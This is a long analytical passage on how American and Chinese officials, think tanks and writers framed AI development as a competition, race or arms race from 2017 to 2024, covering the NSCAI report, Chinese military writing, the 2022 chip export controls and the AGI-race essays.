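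The final report opens with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work use the word "competition" more than a dozen times. They use "race" once, for work the United States should do with its partners, such as discovering vaccines. The most quoted sentence is "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They also call the AI competition a "values competition", citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

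NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* mentions a "race for AI supremacy", but only to deny that it resembles the race to the moon, a comparison Esper had made at the commission's own conference. Neither the letter nor the summary contains the phrase "arms race", though the letter predicts that AI tools will be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts. The summary softens this to "tools of first resort".

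The commissioners wanted the country to win several contests at once, and each came with requests.

| What the United States had to win or protect | What the commission asked for |
|---|---|
| The technology competition as a whole | A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice-president |
| The competition for talent | A second National Defense Education Act, easier visas and green cards for skilled workers, and a digital service academy |
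| The lead in AI research | Non-defence research funding that doubles every year to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Supplies of advanced chips | About $35 billion for American chip-making, and a lead over China of at least two generations |
| Existing technical advantages | Export controls on chip-making machines, coordinated with allies, and closer checks on foreign investment |
| Military superiority | Armed forces and intelligence agencies that are "AI-ready" by 2025 |

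This list includes an indirect reference to Sputnik, which neither text names. Congress passed the first National Defense Education Act in 1958, the year after the satellite's launch, to train more scientists and engineers. To justify the cost, Schmidt and Work also cited the interstate highways, an example Schmidt had used in 2017. Schmidt had not previously asked for export controls.

The commissioners describe a contest that leaves some room for cooperation. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they warn that cutting all technological ties with China would hurt Americans, and that links between researchers in the two countries often benefit both. They propose a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on new technologies. In the executive summary, they oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons, but they want Russia and China to promise, as the United States would, that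 only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Both supporters and critics of the commission's report made its language more military, as did a law firm summarizing it for clients. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021) said the commission's job was to help the country prevail in the AI technology competition "arms race". CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report and called it an "opening salvo". A critical article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, put "military" in its headline, although the words it quotes from Work are about winning "the technology competition".

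### The AI Now timeline

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, published a timeline of this rhetoric in 2023. To compile it, a research fellow set up daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023 for eight phrases, including "AI arms race", "China US AI competition", "China antitrust US", "China US AI privacy" and "China US big tech". The fellow skimmed the headlines and entered the relevant ones in a database, focusing on American media.

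The timeline starts in 2017 and traces the language from technology executives, above all Schmidt, to politicians and then to official bodies. AI Now concludes that a "sporadic talking point" became "an increasingly institutionalized position". Its best evidence is the successor to the NSCAI, which closed on 1 October 2021. That month, Schmidt and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with the same stated goals. They modelled it on a 1956 Rockefeller project that had studied American Cold War strategy.

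The timeline is less reliable on the order of events. It begins a year after the Cruz hearing, where a senator cited a newspaper article to warn about China, so the framing passed from industry to politics less directly than it appears from the timeline. Google alerts mainly report new pages, so most entries for 2017 to 2021 must have come from another kind of search. People who search for past events tend to find the famous ones.

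The timeline also can't show how common the framing was, because it is a hand-picked list and nobody recorded the speeches about AI that did not mention China. Its selection favours one of AI Now's main conclusions, that companies use the rivalry to resist regulation. Three of the eight alerts paired China with antitrust, privacy or "big tech", so they would have turned up such arguments even if they were rare. AI Now also uses "AI race", "arms race" and the commission's phrase "AI-accelerated competition" interchangeably. The timeline is a good guide to who said what and which institutions followed, but it can't show whether or when race language turned into arms race language.

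### Whether it is an arms race

While officials adopted the language of a race, academics debated whether they should. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh focused more on the possible effects of this language than on its accuracy. They argued that it could cause harm even if nobody was racing, by discouraging careful discussion of safety and making it harder to work with the supposed rival. If it helped start a real race, competitors might cut corners on safety, and war would become more likely. The winner might also hold a dangerous amount of power. They suggested that governments and researchers describe AI as a shared project instead.

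Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh inferred these dangers by reasoning and did not measure them. Esper's warning to Congress that rivals "are not slowing down" is an example of the pressure they had in mind, but it doesn't show that the pressure made anyone careless. The best support for their argument is historical. In 2022 Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl pointed out that American nuclear programmes had grown largely out of mistaken beliefs that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union was ahead. This history also undermines Perry's comparison, because the enemy he asked his audience to imagine winning the race to the bomb was never close to winning it.

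In *The Frame Problem* (2019), the political scientist Heather Roff objected to the phrase "arms race" itself. She argued that AI is a set of general techniques with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon, that private companies do most of the work on it, and that nobody can neatly separate the military part from the rest. Calling all of this an arms race treats hospital software and translation programs as armaments. Schmidt had made a similar point two years earlier, if *Defense One* reported him correctly, though he still talked about Sputnik. Roff's objection is a sound argument against the term "arms race", but it doesn't address the word "race" on its own.

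People who thought the term fit defended it in two ways. Odlum and Allen stressed AI's military uses, arguing that a technology can decide wars without being a weapon and that both governments were pursuing AI partly for that reason. Justin Haner and Denise Garcia's *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019) applied the term more narrowly to autonomous weapons, which plainly are arms, and compared the leading developers, including the United States, China and Russia. This largely avoids Roff's objection, but it describes a much smaller contest than the one Perry or the NSCAI had in mind. Haner and Garcia also wanted these weapons regulated internationally, so, like the signatories of the 2015 letter, they used the phrase to argue for restraint.

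In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires two or more countries to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. AI did not meet this definition because, by the available estimates, it accounted for less than one percent of the American defence budget. Scharre concluded that militaries were adopting a general-purpose technology, as they had once adopted computers. The definition may be too strict, since a government can respond to a rival by moving money from tanks to AI-guided drones without raising its total spending. Outsiders also know little about what China spends.

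James Lewis, who worked on technology policy at CSIS for many years, later restated the objection in a commentary for CEPA, another Washington think tank. In earlier arms races, he argues, anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles. AI has so many possible measures, from research spending to business adoption, that people can support any story by choosing carefully among them. He regards most declarations of an arms race as political tools for demanding money, attacking those in office or calling for measures against the danger.

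Scharre thought the phrase was wrong but could still do harm. A military that believes it is in a race may deploy AI systems before testing them properly, and its rival may then do the same. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had given much the same warning three years earlier, and it holds whichever definition of an arms race one uses.

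## Chinese military and official writing on AI rivalry, 1988 to 2022

American officials cited a Chinese plan and a Russian president to support their requests. Chinese military writers cited the Pentagon and the White House in much the same way, as Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University found in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). Zeng searched China's largest academic database, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng reviewed them all and used text-analysis software to count words and identify which ones appeared next to each other.

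The authors are mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The earliest, Qian Xiaojiang, wrote in 1988 about American software that helped managers make decisions, and said China should "have some sense of urgency" about studying it. Hardly anyone else wrote on the subject until 2015. The number of articles then rose quickly, but never exceeded about 25 a year.

Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. But Chinese officers may cite the United States just as often when they write about submarines or supply lines, because it has the world's strongest armed forces. Zeng did not collect articles on other subjects for comparison, so the figure is not evidence that AI is a special case.

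The title search also shaped the result. One of the two search words appears in 军事强国, the Chinese term for "military power" in the sense of a strong country. The search therefore easily matched surveys of foreign armies, which naturally discuss the Americans. It missed other relevant work. For example, a 2017 article on AlphaGo and war games by Hu Xiaofeng, of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) National Defence University, and two colleagues has neither search word in its title.

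Zeng's study counted mentions of countries and common words, which shows whom Chinese specialists compared themselves with. It did not count uses of "arms race" or "competition", so it gives no percentage to compare with CSET's figures for English-language news.

### The Third Offset, AlphaGo and the White House

Zeng connects the growth after 2015 with three American events. In late 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to preserve the American military lead through new technology. Many Chinese strategists thought the strategy centred on AI and was meant to keep the United States ahead of China and Russia.

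In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what an army might do with the technology. Hu Xiaofeng was one of its three authors, and a military research fund helped pay for it. Some foreign analysts called AlphaGo's victory China's "Sputnik moment", but Zeng quotes no Chinese author who used the phrase.

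Later in 2016 the White House published a national plan for AI research and a report on preparing for the future of AI. Chinese strategists read the two documents as a sign that the US government was making AI a national strategy. Within a year the Chinese government had issued its own strategy, and some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American one.

The Chinese articles cite these events, which is better evidence than the dates alone. A Hoover Institution essay also concludes that American defence initiatives of the period intensified China's military modernisation. But interest in AI was growing worldwide, and Beijing's 2017 plan gave officers and engineers a reason to write about it regardless of what the Americans did. The American events probably explain the start of the growth better than its continuation.

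### Catching up or overtaking

Most of the 140 articles urge China to hurry. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers believed "the future arms race is an intelligent race". According to Wang, these powers, above all the United States, were trying to widen their lead, so China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang uses arms race language to motivate China but attributes the belief in an arms race to foreigners, much as Americans were quoting Putin that year.

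Hu Xiaofeng made the argument more dramatically in 2016. Hu argued that an army that has fallen behind in machinery can buy new equipment, and one that lacks information systems can build them gradually. But with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war may not leave enough time. The reasoning is the same as in Mark Esper's "We have to get there first" three years later, although Hu did not call this a race in the passage Zeng quotes.

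A few authors disagreed. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and "maximized imagination" could damage the modernisation of the armed forces. Zeng found such caution rare, which is unsurprising because the articles in the collection were by people who had chosen to write about military AI.

From reading the articles, Zeng concludes that Chinese authors admired American AI and wrote more about catching up than about overtaking. Other reviews of Chinese writing support this. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares their fears to the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that alarmed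 Americans during the Cold War. Zeng's and CSET's collections cover some of the same years and similar authors, so they may share articles. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* reports that most Chinese analysts seem to think the PLA is far from using AI in revolutionary ways.

Catching up may have been only the first step. The American specialist Elsa Kania wrote in a 2021 journal article that the PLA "seeks not only to equal but also to overtake" the American military (abstract reproduced in Erickson 2021). Chinese planners also hoped for "leapfrog development", in which a country that is behind skips a stage of technology and comes out ahead. A writer who expected China to leapfrog could therefore truthfully describe it as backward and still want it to win.

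Chinese authors also had a practical reason to stress the gap. CSET found that they often cited it to justify faster investment, and engineers have a stronger case for a larger budget if their country is behind than if it is comfortably ahead. Americans who asked Congress for money had the same incentive. Specialists in both countries could therefore warn that their own side was losing, or soon would be, without having measured the other side accurately.

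None of the 140 articles states official policy. Zeng used only openly available work and warns that it offers insight into the military's position but does not represent it. The main texts for the government's own position are a 2017 plan and a 2018 speech.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan does not contain the phrases "arms race" or "cold war" and does not name the United States.

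The State Council writes near the beginning of the document that "AI has become a new focus of international competition." It says that "the world's major developed countries" are using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". In the translation, all four references to competition between countries are in this paragraph. Most of the many tasks listed afterward concern areas such as farming, hospitals, courts and care for old people.

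The plan comes closest to race language where it sets targets, because these compare China with everyone else.

| Year | Where Chinese AI should stand | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | More than 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China as the world's "primary AI innovation center" | More than 1 trillion yuan |

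The State Council also wants a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of the technology. A coder could reasonably classify these phrases as race language. But the plan is milder than Eric Schmidt's summary, which used the word "dominate". The translation uses "dominant" and "dominated" only to describe the market's role.

Word searches could give a misleading picture of the plan in two other ways. Party documents use military metaphors for all kinds of work, and the plan's "main direction of attack" is improving scientific innovation. The State Council also promises to support "AI competitions" (人工智能竞赛) to popularise science, and a search for "AI race" in Chinese would return mentions of these.

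The State Council's plan does not use arms race language, but one of its six main tasks is to integrate military and civilian AI more closely to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It describes these military uses openly and does not present them as a response to a named enemy.

In Xinhua's English report for foreign readers, *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a major step towards "making the country a global leader in science and technology". This wording expresses the same ambition as the Chinese text but leaves out the countries China would have to pass.

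### Xi Jinping's remarks in October 2018

On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership group of about 25 people. Xinhua published a long summary in Chinese, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English. Xi called faster development of AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining "the initiative in global science and technology competition". He wanted China to occupy "the high ground" in core technologies and keep them "firmly grasped in our own hands".

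The remarks contain no arms race language, and Xinhua's summary mentions neither the United States nor the armed forces. Most of it is about economic growth, public services and the training of researchers. Xinhua chose what to publish, so the summary shows how the leadership wanted to present the session to Chinese readers, but not what the Politburo said about military AI in private.

Translation again affects the tone. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, summarised the same sentence as calling AI an "important strategic tool" for China "to win in global competition". The Chinese verb (赢得) does mean "win", but its object is the initiative (主动权). Omitting that word turns a wish for a good position in a contest into a wish to win it. Under a strict coding guide, DigiChina's version would count as competition and the shorter one as race language.

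People who read Chinese state media in English got a third version. DigiChina's editor noted that official outlets had given much less detail in English, as they often do. China Daily's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018) begins with high-quality economic growth.

Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also spoke about rivalry that year in a lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature. He called AI "the new high ground in strategic competition" and said developed countries were trying to "grasp dominance" in science and technology. He also described a "devil camp" of people who thought AI might start a third world war, a fear Elon Musk had expressed the year before. But most of the lecture, titled "The Innovative Development and Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence", was about the history, uses and limits of AI. DigiChina published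 a translation under the headline *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), which made competition more prominent than Tan had.

### Warnings about an AI arms race

The term "arms race" appears more often in accounts of what Chinese officials told foreigners. Gregory Allen, who had endorsed Putin's remark on CNN's website in 2017, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he wrote that concern about "arms race dynamics" had begun to appear among Chinese officials and in government reports.

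Allen's examples are narrower than his summary. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told an international conference that countries should cooperate "to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". One official feared that states would attack more readily if machines took the risks instead of soldiers. A scholar at a PLA think tank privately supported something like arms control for AI, though he thought it would be very hard to monitor. None of the three uses the phrase "arms race" in Allen's quotations. The phrase does appear in a September 2018 white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, which advised Beijing to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries".

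Press coverage made the warning sound more unanimous than it was. *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019), an article in The Verge, attributed the worries of some Chinese officials and experts to the whole country. Allen had reported that most Chinese leaders considered greater military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. He saw no necessary contradiction between the worry and the pursuit, because governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

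Chinese speakers also discussed military AI openly in front of foreigners. Delegates from 67 countries attended the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in October 2018. There, the Chinese general Ding Xiangrong described the aim of narrowing the gap with the most advanced armed forces, and an executive of a large Chinese defence company predicted battlefields with "no people fighting". In Yang Tiehu's report for the Global Times website, *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势* (2018), an official of China's arms control association called military AI the general trend. Yang wrote that military powers were hurrying to secure an early position in AI.

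### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China's diplomats supported a binding agreement in December 2016. In April 2018 they said they wanted to ban the use, but not the development, of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

The diplomats defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would have covered very little. A weapon qualified only if it was lethal, operated without any human control throughout its task, could not be switched off, killed regardless of the target, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. A machine that hunted soldiers by itself would therefore not qualify if it had an off switch. The PLA's own dictionary of military terms defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes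 and destroys enemy targets. On the day the diplomats announced their support for a ban, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

Kania suggested that Beijing might want to pressure democracies, whose voters care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open. Allen considered the narrow definition the best evidence that China's concern might be insincere. Both suspicions are reasonable, though the United States and Russia rejected even the idea of a ban.

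In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper on military AI to a UN conference in Geneva. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021). The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) argues that regulation would help to "prevent arms race". It asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use military AI to "pursue hegemony".

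Beijing regularly accuses Washington of hegemony, so readers would have known that the ministry mainly meant the United States. In the paper's final paragraph, the ministry also opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and "man-made barriers" in science and technology. By 2021 the United States had restricted sales to several Chinese technology companies, and these phrases match Beijing's usual complaints about such measures. The ministry was therefore both warning about an arms race and arguing for China's access to technology. It accepted that countries would build "advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence, and did not offer to stop developing weapons. In a working paper for the UN talks the following year, China (2022) asked for a balance between legitimate defence and humanitarian concerns.

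### Messages at home and abroad

In *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, Christina Ellis (2026) argues that Beijing deliberately tailored what it said about autonomous weapons, promising regulation to foreigners while keeping its freedom of action at home. Ellis coded 15 international and 16 domestic Chinese documents line by line. The documents extend beyond 2022, and 31 hand-picked texts can't show how common each message was. They are also weak evidence of intention, since diplomats and officers would write differently about weapons even if nobody had told them to.

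Chinese military and official writing on AI varied in tone. In January 2019, a few weeks before Allen's report on Chinese fears of an arms race, Li Minghai of the National Defence University called AI a "war-winning mechanism" in the *PLA Daily*, as The Washington Times (2019) reported. In the United States, Geoff Odlum of the State Department and Esper at the Pentagon differed in much the same way.

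Chinese specialists also discussed the danger of an arms race among themselves. *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* (Huang Zhong, 2019), an article on AI and international relations in a Chinese-language journal, predicted that AI would set off "a new round of arms race" (新一轮军备竞赛) and make Western countries more willing to attack smaller ones. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* describes a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, in which many defence experts worried that AI could cause uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. The official who spoke to Allen about a lower threshold for war expressed a similar concern.

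Some foreigners heard Chinese speakers use race language. At the World Peace Forum in 2018, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University presented a study that placed China "in a race of 'two giants'" with the United States. The study ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture capital, a far more confident assessment than those in most of the military articles Zeng read.

The messages to Chinese and foreign audiences differed most in what they recommended. Military authors told Chinese readers that American progress was a reason to invest faster, while diplomats told foreigners that military competition was a reason for common rules. Chinese newspapers also reported the diplomats' argument. According to CCAS's *China presents its position paper on application of AI in the military*, *People's Daily* described the 2021 position paper as an effort by China to lead international security governance.

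## The chip export controls and the language of both governments, 2022 to 2024

When Chinese diplomats complained about "man-made barriers" in technology in December 2021, Washington was mostly restricting sales to particular Chinese companies. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to the whole country. In a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named three targets: China's purchases of advanced computing chips, its supercomputers, and its own production of advanced chips.

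American companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for AI, and some of the rules also covered chips that foreign firms made with American equipment. Suppliers also needed a licence to supply factories in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more modern chips), working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or make these chips.

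The Commerce Department widened the rules twice in the next two years. In October 2023 it closed a gap that had let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell slightly weaker versions of its chips to Chinese customers. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-speed memory that AI chips need, more chip-making tools and 140 companies. A week before President Biden left office, it issued a worldwide licensing system to stop China from getting American technology through third countries. Axios (2025) called this the administration's "final swing at China's AI industry". The Trump administration later loosened some of the controls.

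The bureau called the original rules "targeted updates". *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the think tank CSIS, called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". As with the NSCAI's report a year earlier, outside experts used more forceful language than the officials whose policy they were explaining.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given the main argument for the controls three weeks before they appeared. On 16 September 2022 he spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had helped found to continue the commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he says the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He says this is no longer enough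 for advanced chips: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Under the sliding scale, the United States could sell China an older chip once it had a better one, so both countries could advance. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a delay in China is as useful as a breakthrough in America, which makes the contest over those chips close to zero-sum, although Sullivan did not use the term. He also went further than the NSCAI, which had asked for a lead of at least two generations. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) described the "Sullivan doctrine" as an effort to stay several generations ahead, which sounds more like the policy he was abandoning.

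Sullivan did not use the word "race" in the September speech. He referred to "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", and mentioned the Manhattan Project only to say that a new $52 billion law to support chip-making cost more. A strict coder would classify the speech as describing competition rather than a race. Yet it has most elements of a race: a leader, a pursuer and a gap between them. It lacks a finish line, because Sullivan did not say how large a lead would be enough.

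On 12 October, five days after the rules came out, Sullivan presented Biden's National Security Strategy at Georgetown University. In this second set of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to describe strict rules around a few critical technologies. He said think tanks had discussed the concept for years and added, "We are now implementing it."

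His reasons were now mainly military. He called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and said the technologies they covered were used in weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. The bureau's press release gave similar reasons and quoted Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, who also cited China's wish to "become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". Her wording was a fairer summary of the 2017 plan than Schmidt's "dominate".

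Sullivan's two explanations are compatible, but a "small yard" suggests restraint, while the goal of the largest possible lead has no upper limit. Advanced chips also train commercial AI systems as well as military ones, so restricting them affects more than the phrase "small yard" suggests.

Sullivan chose his words about China with some care. When a Georgetown student asked about the strategy's use of "PRC" instead of "China", he said it was very important "that this not become Americans vs. Chinese", according to Georgetown University's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Unveils Biden's National Security Strategy*. Two years later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), he still spoke of "intense geopolitical competition". He later described the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell", combined with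 enough diplomacy to prevent a conflict.

### What officials said in private

According to two Axios journalists, Biden's officials were blunter when they were not speaking for publication. Their column *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before Biden left office, reported that "every background conversation" with his senior officials "came back to China". The officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the journalists wrote that they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" and "basically said" that nothing else mattered.

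The column's account of the private conversations is useful evidence of priorities but weak evidence of wording, because it gives no names, dates or direct quotations, and "basically" signals a paraphrase. The journalists also interviewed Sullivan on the record for the column. They use the phrase "AI arms race" twice themselves, but it never appears in his quoted words, which are mostly about the power of private companies and the need to manage risks. They report that he also wanted Donald Trump to try to agree on a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping, as governments had done for nuclear weapons.

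Later writers have blurred some of these distinctions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts the sentence about background conversations after Sullivan's name, but the journalists were describing their talks with many officials.

The gap between public and private language was probably smaller than the column implies. The September speech made clear that Washington wanted to stay ahead of China for the sake of staying ahead. In private, officials seem to have given this aim a different weight relative to everything else they said about AI in public.

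### The race for AGI

Sullivan had not specified an endpoint for the AI race, but during 2024 several American writers, and then an official commission, named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as that endpoint. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes three beliefs that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or lasting dominance. All three make the contest more urgent. If AGI is near, governments must act now, and if it arrives suddenly, a lead of a few months could matter. But only the belief in lasting dominance makes second place worthless, because without it a country that came second could catch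 up, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

The idea had circulated privately for years. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". He wanted billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

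In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power supply to beat China. He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implied that it had not yet done so. He was urging Americans to start racing before China did.

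He also thought a comfortable lead would make AGI safer, because the leader could use some of the extra time for safety research. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared in 2018 that talk of a race would encourage people to cut corners on safety. Both arguments are plausible. A government that knows it is two years ahead can slow down, but people seeking money for a race rarely tell the government that its rival is that far behind.

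Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for health, prosperity and peace. In the section on geopolitics, he proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips. It would then use military superiority as the stick and a share of AI's benefits as the carrot.

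Amodei's term "entente", a diplomatic word for a friendly understanding between countries, sounds much gentler than "arms race", but his proposal depends on one side winning a military lead. Both he and Aschenbrenner would offer the losers a share of AI's benefits, Amodei if they stopped competing with the coalition and Aschenbrenner if they accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Amodei's essay probably uses arms-race language much less often than "Situational Awareness", though both recommend building faster and restricting chips.

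The language appeared in an official document on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. In its first recommendation, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also asked for long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. This counts as arms race language even on a strict definition, because the Manhattan Project built a weapon in wartime. But the recommendation was only advisory and was not the policy of the Biden administration.

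The Manhattan Project comparison was used differently over time. In 2017, Altman reportedly applied it to something China was doing. Sullivan used it in 2022 as a measure of cost, and in 2024 the commission used it as a model for what the United States should do.

Transformer also suggests that worries about AGI partly drove the 2022 export controls. Neither Sullivan's September speech nor the bureau's press release mentions AGI, so this claim rests on what officials believed rather than what they said at the time. The article is more reliable on the essays than on the rules. It states that the 2022 controls covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but the press release lists only chips, supercomputers and the means of making them. The article's writer is also involved in the debate, having written a forthcoming critical paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Transformer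 discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported CSET and RAND.

A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the stronger versions of the AGI race story come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) more cautiously finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also notes that the two countries have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The chip rules were a step towards such controls, however, and the paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

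The critics have to account for the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, who, according to Transformer, have all said that they want to build AGI. Their statements show that there are Chinese competitors, but not that the state has entered a race. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also less dramatic. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something useful in many industries more than a single prize.

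### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials responded to the chip rules within a day. On 8 October 2022, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Washington of using them to preserve its "technological hegemony", as Reuters (2022) translated the phrase. The Independent translated it as "sci-tech hegemony" and also quoted her as saying that the United States wanted to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". Mao predicted that the measures would backfire and isolate the United States.

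The commerce ministry followed with its own criticism on 10 October, according to *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022). It also objected that Washington had put 31 Chinese organisations on its "unverified list" of companies whose use of American goods US officials cannot check. The same day, China Daily (2022) quoted Mao on the harm to supply chains and the world economy, and carried a claim that the rules were part of a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". Mao was more defiant in *No restriction will stop China's sci-tech from advancing* (2022), a short report by the state broadcaster CGTN. By 14 October, according to China Daily, she was condemning "bullying practices in sci-tech".

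The clearest exchange about competition itself came on 13 October, when a Reuters journalist told Mao that, according to Biden's new strategy, the United States "must win the competition against China". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (2022), the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records her reply: "We oppose the outdated Cold War mentality and zero-sum mindset." She also rejected any rhetoric that "plays up" competition between major powers. Mao was therefore objecting to the framing as well as the policy, and she did not promise that China would win.

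Opinion writers in the state media took up the same theme. In a column for CGTN that November, Lamb (2022) criticised Sullivan's September speech and the strategy's "ideological Cold War mentality". CGTN stated that the views were Lamb's own, so the column is not a government statement, though it shows what the broadcaster was willing to publish.

A year later the commerce ministry used much the same words about the widened rules. In Business Today's *China Accuses US of Abusing Export Control on Semiconductors* (2023), a spokesperson accuses the United States of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and engaging in "unilateral bullying". The spokesperson also makes an argument that an American chip company could have made, defending market rules and a highly globalised chip industry.

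That statement came out on 18 October 2023, the same day Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese investment abroad. The initiative's drafters had had a year to consider the first export controls, but the wider rules were only a day old, and the timing does not show that the initiative was a reply to them.

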